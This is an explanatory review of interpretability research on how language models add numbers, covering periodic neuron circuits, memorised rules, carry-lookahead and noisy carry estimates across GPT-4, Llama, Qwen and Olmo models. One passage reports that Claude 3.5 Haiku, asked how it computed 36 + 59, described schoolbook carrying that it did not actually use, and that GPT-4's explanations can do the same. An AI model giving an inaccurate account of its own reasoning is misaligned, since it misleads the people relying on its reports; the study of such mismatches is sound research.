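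Llama3-8B had relevant rules even for the problems it got wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had slightly more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct number less total support.

The paper concludes that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", yet it also describes each neuron as a memorised rule. Whether that counts as memorisation depends on the neuron. About 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responds to all of them has to compare the two operands, which is a rough kind of subtraction, rather than recall a particular problem.

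### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic has done a similar study of its own closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains the method. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to interpret, then graph which parts influence which others as the model produces an answer.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses what the Anthropic researchers found for 36 + 59. One path through the model uses stored associations between problems and answers to estimate the sum at around 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

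Neither path could get the answer alone, but combining them gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it and the last digit is right. A method that uses rough estimates can therefore be exact, at least over the range in which the estimates are that close.

The path for the last digit acts like a piece table with at most a hundred entries. Levesque's Book B also contains such a table, and he considers using it to be addition. The other path also relies on stored material, but the model does not need to have stored the full sum 36 + 59 = 95.

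When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude did not use it here. GPT-4's explanations of its own sums could also describe a method it did not use.

The graph only approximates what the model does, and Anthropic said when announcing the work that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. The account of 36 + 59 also covers only one sum in one model and does not show how often the model uses these paths.

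### Months, hours and ordinary sums in one circuit

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann give an example of a more general mechanism from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted six places round it.

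Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. When they copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, it tended to answer February. When the model gave the wrong month, as for twenty months after October, this method still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

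They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For four hours after 18:00, the groups with the four shortest periods establish the following:

| Period | Remainder of 18 + 4 | Numbers up to 100 that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … , 92 |
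| 10 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … , 92 |
| 20 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |

The groups with periods of 50 and 100 can then separate 22 from the other four. Switching off all 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP instead reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors occurred when both operands were large. Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

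Queloz and Beckmann call this a "truly general and reliable algorithm" and think it gives us reason to trust the model on sums it has not seen. The study supports the claim that one circuit serves several kinds of question. It does not show that the circuit works for numbers of any length, because Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums of numbers up to 100, and the model got about 5% of them wrong. A set of dials whose longest period is 100 also gives the same reading for 14 and 114. When the researchers copied activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Queloz and Beckmann treat soundness as relative to a range of cases, so they could accept this limit, but it makes their example much less useful for long sums.

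More helpfully, they argue that a model that uses a heuristic may still be using a sound method, because the heuristic may be one part of that method, as with the estimate of 92. But whether the combination is sound still depends on how often it gives the right answer, and having several parts that work together does not guarantee accuracy.

### One mechanism or several

All five accounts divide the work in much the same way:

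| Study | Model | Rough size | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Slow waves | Fast waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Line and slow dial | Fast dials |
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Llama3-8B | Rules for ranges | Rules for remainders and digit patterns |
| Anthropic, as told by Queloz and Beckmann | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Estimate of about 92 | Last digits |
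| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Long periods | Short periods |

The rules and the dials probably describe largely the same kind of mechanism at different levels. Both *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the rules and the dials must describe the same network in each of those models. For example, a neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 follows a simple rule and is also part of a wave with period 10.

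One of Llama-3.1-8B's 28 addition neurons responds when an even number and an odd number make an odd one, and another responds only when two even numbers make an even one. Alone, each looks like a crude heuristic. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model's answers shifted towards neighbouring numbers, odd instead of even or the reverse. The dial of period 2 helps the model separate odd answers from even ones. For 36 + 59, removing it cuts the lead of 95's score over 94's from 2.88 to 0.88.

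The difference between 28 neurons and 3,200 may also be smaller than it looks. Feucht and colleagues counted the neurons that form the sum in one layer, while *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* counted every important neuron in half the model. Many neurons in later layers may turn a finished sum into a token, as the late MLPs in GPT-J do.

The models also differ. In GPT-2-XL, attention supplies most of the information about remainders, while in GPT-J attention mainly moves the operands and the MLPs do the adding. The dials don't fully explain how GPT-J adds, either. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of its most important neurons with the values their formula predicts, the model kept only about 75% of its original performance.

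The disagreement about whether there is an algorithm depends on how the MLPs turn the dials, a step that nobody has isolated. If they follow the same rule for every pair of numbers, the heuristics are parts of an algorithm that works only over a limited range. If their responses merely resemble waves and have gaps for some pairs, "bag of heuristics" is the better description. GPT-J's errors are some evidence for the dials, because misreading a dial would produce errors of ten, but they do not rule out rules with gaps.

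### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined whether three Llama models with between one and eight billion parameters use separate methods for 47 + 85, for a word problem with the same numbers and for a line of code. They listed the most important neurons for each format, and many of the same neurons appeared in all three lists, especially near the top. When they kept only the shared neurons in the later layers and replaced the activity of the rest with its average, addition remained almost intact. Doing this to the shared neurons instead quickly ruined it.

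The same team then looked for sums that Llama-3-8B solved in another format but not as plain symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions, while copying the activity of equally many random neurons corrected almost none.

This shows that the shared neurons control the answer in every format, but it tells us less about why the original attempts failed. In the successful run, the model had already worked out the same sum, so copying those neurons' values into the failed run supplies the right answer. The failed run could have gone wrong anywhere before that point, including in how the model read the question.

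The neurons' roles varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although a much higher share overlapped partially. The results still suggest that a model can use much the same mechanism to add in every format, even if it is more accurate in some than in others.

### Removing memorised material

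*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) provides the strongest internal evidence for memorisation. The researchers edited a model of about seven billion parameters to remove the parts of its weights most associated with memorisation. The edit damaged arithmetic in particular. The model's score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%. On one school word problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original but got the calculation wrong.

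The paper suggests that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that it may do precise calculations with parts of its weights that it uses for little else. An edit that removes memorised facts could remove those specialised parts too. The circuit in Llama-3.1-8B shows that the second explanation is realistic, since 28 neurons do most of the adding in their layer and removing them lowers the model's accuracy by 71 points. The damage to arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised whole sums.

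The result would also make sense if a model combined memorised pieces with a calculation. A table of last digits is memorised and used only for arithmetic, and so are the rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Removing them would break the addition even if the model had never memorised any complete sum from the test.

Studies of short sums mostly find this mixture. Models learn from text how to represent numbers, store small facts and rules in their parameters, and combine these to add the numbers they are given. GPT-2-XL could not have solved held-out sums without this combining, so "memorised" is an incomplete description. "Computed" omits the stored material and wrongly suggests the reliability of a calculator. If GPT-4 adds its chunks in a similar way, it uses both memory and calculation on every pair.

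## How models carry across the digits of long numbers

In the short sums that researchers have traced inside open models, the whole answer is usually a single token, so no carry has to cross from one token to the next. In a ten-digit sum, GPT-4 may have to pass carries across three token boundaries. It also writes the leading token first, so it has to account for any carry into that token before it writes the lower digits of the answer.

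### Can a fixed number of layers carry any distance?

School addition works through the columns from right to left, because each column needs the carry from the one before it, so adding two 100-digit numbers takes 100 steps. A forward pass has only as many steps as the network has layers. This might suggest that a network can't add long numbers in one pass, and that its correct answers must come from somewhere else, such as memory.

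Chip designers faced a similar problem, since a circuit that handles carries one column at a time is slow. Their solution, carry-lookahead, works because whether a column produces a carry depends on the column to its right only if its own two digits total 9. A higher total always produces a carry, and a lower one never does. In *On the Design and Analysis of Quaternary Serial and Parallel Adders* (2010), a column that totals 10 or more "generates" a carry, and one that totals 9 "propagates" a carry from the right.

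Here is the method on 2748 + 1253:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 and 1 | 7 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 8 and 3 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Effect on carries | Stops them | Propagates | Propagates | Generates |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The carry into the thousands column depends on the first column to its right that doesn't total 9. Here that column totals 11, so there is a carry and the leading digit is 4. If the second operand were 1251, all three columns to the right of the thousands would total 9, so there would be no carry and the answer would be 3999.

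This search can run for every column at the same time. *Improved Quantum Ternary Arithmetics* (2015) describes a circuit for base-three numbers that finds all the carries this way. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the numbers' length, while for column-by-column carrying it is proportional to the length.

An attention head in a transformer can find the nearest token that meets some condition in one step, however far away it is. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can add two numbers and write the leading digit first. To decide whether a column receives a carry, their procedure finds the nearest column to its right that totals 10 or more and the nearest that totals 8 or less. The column receives a carry if the one totalling 10 or more is nearer.

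The size of the network needed to add two numbers depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each internal value. If the precision stays fixed as the operands get longer, three layers are enough, but the layers in the proof become about four times as wide each time the operands double in length. If the precision can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, a network of one fixed size can add numbers of any length. Feng and colleagues consider ordinary 32-bit values precise enough for inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

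The proof also covers numbers split into chunks of three digits. Adding these chunks is addition in base 1,000, where a pair of chunks that totals 999 passes on an incoming carry, just as a pair of digits that totals 9 does in base ten. But Feng and colleagues split numbers from the right, while GPT-4's tokeniser splits them from the left. The proof therefore fits GPT-4 most directly when the operands and the answer all have the same length, so that their chunks line up.

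Such a proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained networks of three and five layers on 51 million random sums at a time. On numbers of up to 32 digits, the best network got 99.2% of sums right with 32-bit values and 94.1% with a 16-bit format. There are about 10⁶⁴ pairs of such numbers, so the networks can't have memorised the test sums.

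The result is weaker evidence about long carries, because random sums rarely contain several columns in a row that total 9. A network that checked only the next three columns, and assumed there was no carry if all three totalled 9, would get about 98.7% of 32-digit sums right. Checking four columns would raise that to 99.9%. But a limited number of layers is no reason to think that GPT-4 must have memorised its long sums.

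### Small networks trained only to add

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed how a network with one layer and three attention heads adds five-digit numbers. The network reads one digit per token, and they trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums.

To write the thousands digit, the network uses each head for a different column. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. Another checks whether the hundreds column generates a carry, totals 9 or does neither. The last checks whether the tens column generates a carry. These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez suggest that the network's MLP has memorised the right digit for each combination, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

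If this account is right, the network uses a piece table that looks two columns ahead, so it can add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that totals 9, but fails on 445 + 555, where it passes through two. Only about 1.4% of random five-digit sums contain a carry chain that long, and the network's accuracy is about 99%.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tried to fix this fault. Adding a second layer to the one-layer network worked, but adding heads or training on more sums with long carries did not. They then trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and altered 60% of the training problems so that rare cases such as runs of 9s came up often. They tested each network on a million questions, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes. Such networks can add 5555555555 and 4444444448,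 where a carry from the units passes through nine columns.

These networks use a form of carry-lookahead. Each column gets one of three labels, "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain", and an uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 2748 + 1253, the tens and hundreds are uncertain because each sums to 9, and both become "carry" because the units sum to 11.

Quirke and colleagues checked this account with causal interventions on four of the networks. When they copied in activity from a sum that differed only in the deciding carry, only the digit that depended on that carry changed. In one five-digit network, they left 48 of the 152 components working normally and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

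Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that other small networks split the task in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where carries go and applies them. Kruthoff also reports "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement in three seven-billion-parameter language models.

So training can produce an exact method of carrying that works in a single pass. But these networks had an easier task than GPT-4, because each one adds numbers of a single length, reads one digit per token, learns only arithmetic and is trained repeatedly on the hardest cases. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models carry this way, and they point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add differently.

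### Reading carries inside general models

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for carries in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on general text. Yan trained probes on the activity after each of the model's 32 layers, measured just before the model writes its answer. By about layer 14, the probes could recognise the form of the expression, such as whether both operands were the same number. By layer 19, they could read the carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly, and they could read the total at about the same depth. They could read the individual digits of the answer at around layer 28. When Yan converted the activity after each layer into a predicted answer, the correct token most often became the top prediction at layer 30. Yan takes this sequence as support for the view that the model computes its answers rather than recalling memorised ones.

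The sequence looks more like calculation than recall, but the carries are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Llama-3 encodes a three-digit number as one token, so these carries never pass from one token to another. A probe might detect them only because they follow from the operands and the total, which the model represents anyway. Yan did not test whether altering the carry signals changes the answer.

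In experiments on Olmo 3, Dalton used probes to read the carries from the model's activity while it was writing out its working. Dalton then tried to switch a carry on or off by altering that activity, in problems where only one digit of the answer should change. On 64 pairs of problems, the best method gave the expected answer 12.5% of the time, and directly copying activity from one problem to the other never did. The model may not use the signal that the probes detected, or Dalton may have changed it in the wrong places.

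Wang, Yu and Ming (2024), in *Is Transformer a Stochastic Parrot?*, also traced carries in a pretrained model. They found that attention moves carry information in fixed patterns, but concluded that most of the model's reasoning relies on statistical patterns. Both can be true if the model estimates carries instead of computing them exactly.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose such an account in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that represents each digit as one token. When three numbers are added, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

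Their account uses a quantity called the carry potential, written Φ. If the columns to the right of a given digit total r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, starting with the nearest, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens total 14 and the units total 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. This is the same as adding everything to the right of the hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100.

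Wen and colleagues suggest that the model forms an estimate of Φ that is slightly off and then rounds it down. An estimate of 1.45 or 1.6 instead of 1.51 does no harm. But if Φ is 1.98 and the model's estimate is 2.01, it carries 2 instead of 1 and writes a digit that is one too high. If the estimation error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

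Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The value of σ that best fits Qwen3-4B's mistakes is about 0.05, which gives these predictions:

| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% |

The model's off-by-one errors followed this curve fairly well (R² = 0.80), with many mistakes near whole numbers and very few halfway between them.

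The model's internal activity also varied smoothly with Φ. When the researchers pushed this activity towards a higher or lower carry, the digit changed, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. But they did this in the last layer, where the next token is nearly determined, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model arrived at its estimate.

Wen and colleagues then used their account to correct the model's answers. One probe estimated the last digit of the column's total and another estimated Φ. They replaced the model's digit when no carry within 0.1 of the estimated Φ could produce it from that total. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. In a separate test, 96.0% of digits were right when the method used the true carry and the probe's column total, compared with 90.5% when it used the true column total and an estimated carry. So the model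 mostly represented column totals correctly, but represented the carry less reliably.

A model that works like this is computing, since its estimate depends on the digits it is given and it can answer sums that were not in its training data. But it has no exact rule for carrying. Each extra column that totals 9 brings Φ about ten times closer to a whole number. In a sum of two numbers, if the next three columns each total 9, Φ is between 0.999 and 1.001 whether or not a carry arrives from further right, so with σ at 0.05 the model's choice of whether to carry is close to chance.

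This would explain why large models make most of their carry errors where a column's total is close to the limit, and why smaller ones seem to look only a digit or so ahead. It would also explain why sums of several numbers are so hard. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. GPT-4o is also much less accurate with more operands. When Feng and colleagues told it to answer without showing any working, it got 97.5% of seven-digit sums right with two operands but only 69.2% with three.

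### Networks that can't avoid carrying

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers in a single pass. Carries matter more in multiplication, where they can reach 30 for numbers of this length. The training problems also included many with several carries.

With a space between the digits, the best network got 89% of new problems right. Without spaces, a single training run reached 1%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because the network can use each one to prepare the next digit. After training, the activity at a space represented the incoming carry as a position on a ring. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a problem with a different carry, the network wrote the digit that fitted the new carry up to 84% of the time.

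They argue that studies of large pretrained models find heuristics because the models' training data "never forced a systematic carry". This is plausible for addition. A model that handles only short carry chains gets nearly all random sums right, so training on them does little to teach it longer chains. Quirke and colleagues' networks fit this explanation, since they learned exact carrying from data full of long chains. But OpenAI may have included sums with long chains in GPT-4's training text.

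The multiplication networks represent carries explicitly, yet their remaining mistakes were nearly always off by one. Off-by-one errors in GPT-4's answers therefore can't show whether it has an explicit carry or only an estimate.

Extra tokens probably don't explain why commas helped GPT-3.5, since spaces that left the grouping unchanged did not.

### What written working changes

A scratchpad removes the need to look ahead. Take 483126615 + 351873826, where a carry has to pass through a pair of chunks that totals 999. A model that writes out its working can start at the right:

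1. 615 + 826 = 1441, so write 441 and carry 1.
2. 126 + 873 + 1 = 1000, so write 000 and carry 1.
3. 483 + 351 + 1 = 835.

The answer is 835000441. By the second step, the model has already written that there is a carry, so it doesn't have to work out whether one will arrive. However many pairs total 999, each step involves only two chunks and a carry. So a model that has memorised the chunk sums can add numbers of any length, as long as it keeps track of its position.

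Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication network reached 100% accuracy when it wrote out its working. They then excluded written working from their study, because it puts the calculation in the output and leaves little to find inside the network.

But a model might write plausible working without using it. Dalton tested this on three versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of its post-training. The first had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third also from rewards for correct answers. Each version finished sums from working that it or another version had written. All three were more accurate with the third version's working, so its working was more useful.

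Dalton then stopped the models from attending to parts of the working as they continued it, and counted how often the digit in the relevant column changed. Hiding the statement that applies a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the digit no more often than hiding a random statement. The model could still read the carry in the previous statement, where it was calculated. When Dalton hid both statements, the third version's digit changed more often than when two random statements were hidden. For the first version, the difference was too small to be sure of.

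The third version therefore seems to use its written carries, at least in part. Hiding them also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so some of the effect may have been unrelated to the carry itself. GPT-4 may have made less use of such written steps, since prompts to add step by step did not help it in Motohiro's test.

### Does GPT-4 carry in the same way?

The theory covers transformers in general, so it applies to GPT-4. Nothing about GPT-4's architecture prevents it from adding ten-digit numbers exactly in a single pass per chunk. The theory can't show whether training led GPT-4 to an exact method.

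The best outside evidence that GPT-4 estimates carries is that GPT-3.5, a model in the same family, makes mistakes that fit this method. Its errors on sums written with commas were mostly off by one at the position where a carry arrives. We can check whether a noisy estimate would produce about as many errors as GPT-3.5 made. For random three-digit chunks, an estimate with noise σ, measured in thousands, gives a wrong carry at roughly 0.8σ of the boundaries between chunks. GPT-3.5 missed 25 of 1,300 sums, each with two boundaries, so it went wrong at about 1% of the boundaries. That corresponds to a σ of 0.012, or estimating the total of the next pair of chunks to within about 12. An exact method that looked only one chunk ahead would be expected to make fewer than one mistake in the whole test, so limited lookahead can't explain the 25 errors.

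If the estimate is right, about 98% of these mistakes should occur where the next pair of chunks totals between 976 and 1,024, a range that contains fewer than 5% of random pairs. Nobody seems to have checked this, but the answers that testers have already collected would be enough to do so.

GPT-4 Turbo's missed carry in 528216453043329 + 470786533633379 partly fits this account. The chunks after the first give Φ = 1.003, and with σ = 0.012 the model would miss such a carry about 40% of the time. But the model gave the wrong chunk a probability close to 1, which is surprising in a borderline case.

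There are also good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to GPT-4. It reportedly has about 450 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and a larger model may estimate carries much more precisely or use another method altogether. Wen and colleagues studied single-digit tokens and expect carry signals to be harder to separate in models that group digits. When the chunks of two numbers don't line up, GPT-4 also has to regroup the digits, which none of the networks in these studies had to do. Even the open models differ from one another. Small networks can carry exactly, Qwen3-4B seems to estimate, and Olmo 3 has carry signals that researchers can read but not control.

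Access to GPT-4's weights would let researchers test these possibilities directly. They could compare two sums that differ in a single digit:

- 483126615 + 351873826 = 835000441
- 483126615 + 351873126 = 834999741

Only the first sum has a carry out of the last pair of chunks. Researchers could record GPT-4's activity just before it writes the first chunk of the second sum, and copy parts of it into the first sum at the same point. If the copied parts included the carry signal, GPT-4 would write 834 instead of 835. Researchers could then add more pairs that total 999 between the first and last pairs. If the signal still reached the first chunk after five or ten of these pairs, GPT-4 would have something close to a general algorithm for carrying. If the signal always stopped after one pair, GPT-4 would have a short lookahead. If it faded as the total got closer to the limit, a noisy estimate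 would be more likely.

Researchers could also switch off the components that add one pair of chunks and see which other pairs fail. If every pair failed, GPT-4 would be using one procedure throughout, but if only certain pairs failed, that would suggest a table or separate rules. Researchers would still need the training text to find out how many long carries GPT-4 was trained on, because the weights would not show this.
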